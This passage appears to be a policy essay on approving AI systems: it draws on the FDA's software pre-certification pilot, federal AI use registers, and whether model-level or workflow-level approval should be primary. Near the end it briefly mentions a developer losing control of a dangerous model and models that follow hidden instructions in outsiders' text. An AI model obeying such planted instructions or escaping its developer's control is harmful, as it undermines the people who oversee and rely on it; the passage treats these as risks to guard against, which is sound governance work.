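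**Approval of the organisation.** In 2017 the FDA began testing whether it could appraise a software company once and then review its individual products more lightly. FDA staff looked at how the nine participating companies developed, tested and updated their software, and collected 250 possible measures of performance, such as complaints, defects and withdrawn releases. They learned more from these measures than from written procedures.

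The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) found that information about a company's development process could support the review of several products. But an appraisal of the company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The agency also wasn't ready to identify low-risk devices for which the appraisal alone would be enough. Brief summaries of an appraisal raised more questions for reviewers than they answered.

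The FDA concluded that the approach was impractical without new legislation. The pilot was a limited test because a paperwork law discouraged the agency from enrolling ten or more companies, few devices were eligible, and the first appraisals had no criteria set in advance. A better-designed programme might save more work, but it would still be hard to substitute for product tests, because a company with excellent practices can still build an insulin app on a model that misrecognises patients' speech.

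The invoice company could use the idea on a smaller scale. An outside reviewer might approve the company's methods for choosing test cases, grading results and recording changes, and then look only at the results for each workflow. The reviewer should rerun a few of those tests without warning, because otherwise the company could win approval through good paperwork alone.

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most federal agencies to list their uses of AI in a register every year. They also report on widely used commercial AI in consolidated form and disclose waivers of the minimum practices.

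A company should update its register of AI workflows whenever one changes, because a supplier may give 60 days' notice of a model's shutdown and a yearly update would be too slow. Each entry should record the exact model version, shared data sources, owner and fallback staff. The company might then find that 140 of its 200 workflows use the same model and that 30 of them name the same two clerks as their fallback. It could move some workflows to another model and rehearse a day without the shared one.

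A regulator could use a wider register to see when many hospitals or banks depend on the same model, which no single hospital or bank could see. An attacker could also use the register to choose which model to study, so the full version should not be public. Models from different suppliers can make the same mistakes, so the register should include results on a common set of difficult cases as well as suppliers' names.

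### Whether model approval should come first

The case for making model approval primary is strongest before any workflow exists. A developer may run a dangerous model internally, or lose control of it, before any customer has applied for workflow approval. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies. The developer is also the only party that can change the model's training, and there are far fewer developers to supervise than customers. Waiting for evidence from individual workflows would be a mistake when the harm can't be reversed.

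The argument against approving models is that approval gives little information about the job a model will do. Developers can't test every use in advance, a difficulty the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes. A model can meet every general standard and still pay the wrong company in a corporate group. Customers might also skip their own tests because a model has official approval, as a hospital might have trusted the reported performance of Epic's sepsis program.

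O'Keefe's view that some safety measures belong to the model and others to the setting fits this evidence better than a general rule about which approval is primary. Model approval should be able to block a model because of harms that don't depend on the task, including harms from the developer's own use. Passing it should count for very little in deciding whether a model can pay invoices or summarise medical letters.

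The benefits agency could combine model-level checks with workflow approval. A model that readily follows hidden instructions should be ineligible for the agency's workflow, while one that resists them still has to perform well on the agency's own letters, with its own caseworkers. If someone later finds a way around that resistance, the agency could use the register to find every workflow that reads outsiders' text with that model, suspend those the same day, and keep running the ones that read only its own records.
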